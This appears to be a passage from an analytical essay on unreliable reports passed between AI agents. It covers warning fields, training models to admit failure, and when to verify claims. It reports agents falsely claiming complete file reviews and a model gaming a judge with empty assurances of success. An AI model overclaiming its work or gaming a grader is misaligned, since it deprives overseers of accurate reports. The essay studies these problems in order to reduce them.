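An agent that relays a finding may drop the doubts that came with it. A separate field for warnings might preserve those doubts. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks*, tried this with the Open Floor Protocol, a standard format for messages between conversational agents. The format has one field for the text and another, called a "whisper", for notes to the next agent.

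A GPT-3.5 agent answered 310 prompts about invented subjects, such as a lost library with writings by extraterrestrials. Two GPT-4o agents then revised each answer in turn. The first also wrote a note, called a whisper, explaining what seemed invented, and the second read this note before revising. A fourth agent scored all three versions, with lower scores being better. Claims presented as fact and appeals to evidence raised the score, while disclaimers and statements that the content was fictional lowered it.

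The average score fell from about 0.001 to −0.131, improving for 302 of the 310 prompts. These figures are from a November 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the formula and dropped the first version's very large percentages. Nearly all of the change came from added disclaimers. Claims presented as fact became only slightly less frequent, and appeals to evidence became slightly more frequent. Without the disclaimers and statements about fiction, the score would have worsened marginally.

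The instructions made this result likely, because they told the first agent not to add disclaimers and the other two to add them. The experiment also had no comparison group in which the third agent received the text without the whisper. It shows that agents can pass warnings along in this format, but not that the format reduces false claims. A more useful test would be to give an agent a doubtful report about a shared task, with the doubt stated either in the text or in a separate field, and check which version still includes the doubt three agents later.

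### Training models to admit failure

Training the sender could reduce false reports even when nobody can check its messages. The main example is OpenAI's use of rewards for admitting failure on impossible tasks, which are easy to grade because any claim of success must be false. The model gpt-5-thinking, which had this training, gave far fewer deceptive responses than o3.

Later measurements suggest that the honesty models learn from impossible tasks doesn't fully carry over to tasks that are possible but long. In OverclaimBench, GPT-5.6 models often falsely claimed complete reviews, although they could have opened every file. Noticing that a tool is missing is different from reporting that one stopped after 60 of 100 files. To reward honesty about partial work, the grader has to compare the agent's report with a log of what it read. OpenAI and Anthropic both report better behaviour in newer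 models, but neither has published a test that isolates the effect of training on impossible tasks.

A grader that relies on the agent's description can increase false reports. Yang and colleagues point to Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which earned it higher scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

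Rewarding admissions could also teach a model to give up too soon, or to confess to errors it hasn't made, as OpenAI's confession-trained model sometimes did. Developers should therefore measure completed work alongside false reports. Even a perfectly honest agent would send outdated claims and repeat other agents' mistakes, because it can report only what it has found out.

### When checks are slow, wrong or impossible

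Whether a check is worth the time depends on how common false reports are and how much damage they do. In Advani's customer-service data, about 7% of completion claims were false. At that rate, a one-minute check that caught every false claim would save time if each false claim otherwise wasted more than about 14 minutes. Hu and colleagues' checker verified a receipt in about half a millisecond, but repeating the agent's work to confirm it took 17 seconds. A team could reserve slow checks for steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing software or deleting files.

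The checker can also be wrong, and more attempts won't help if its evidence is bad. A second check helps only if its evidence comes from a different source. In all three of Huang and colleagues' systems, the remaining false successes came from evidence that the system treated as reliable. The map system accepted a clear image made from the wrong source. The system that handled files accepted an altered file because someone had changed the list of expected files to match.

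Some claims can't be checked when the message arrives. If a file is still being transferred between sites, the recipient can wait for it until a deadline. If the evidence is in a calendar that only the sender can read, the calendar software could issue a signed receipt to replace the sender's own description. A claim such as "Nothing else uses the old port" is harder to check, because a search can cover only the places somebody thought to look.

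In such cases, the system should mark the message "unverified" and deliver it, instead of treating it as true or false. The recipient can then start work that is easy to reverse. For example, an agent told that the old port is unused could prepare the new settings immediately, but leave the port open until its traffic log has stayed empty for a while.
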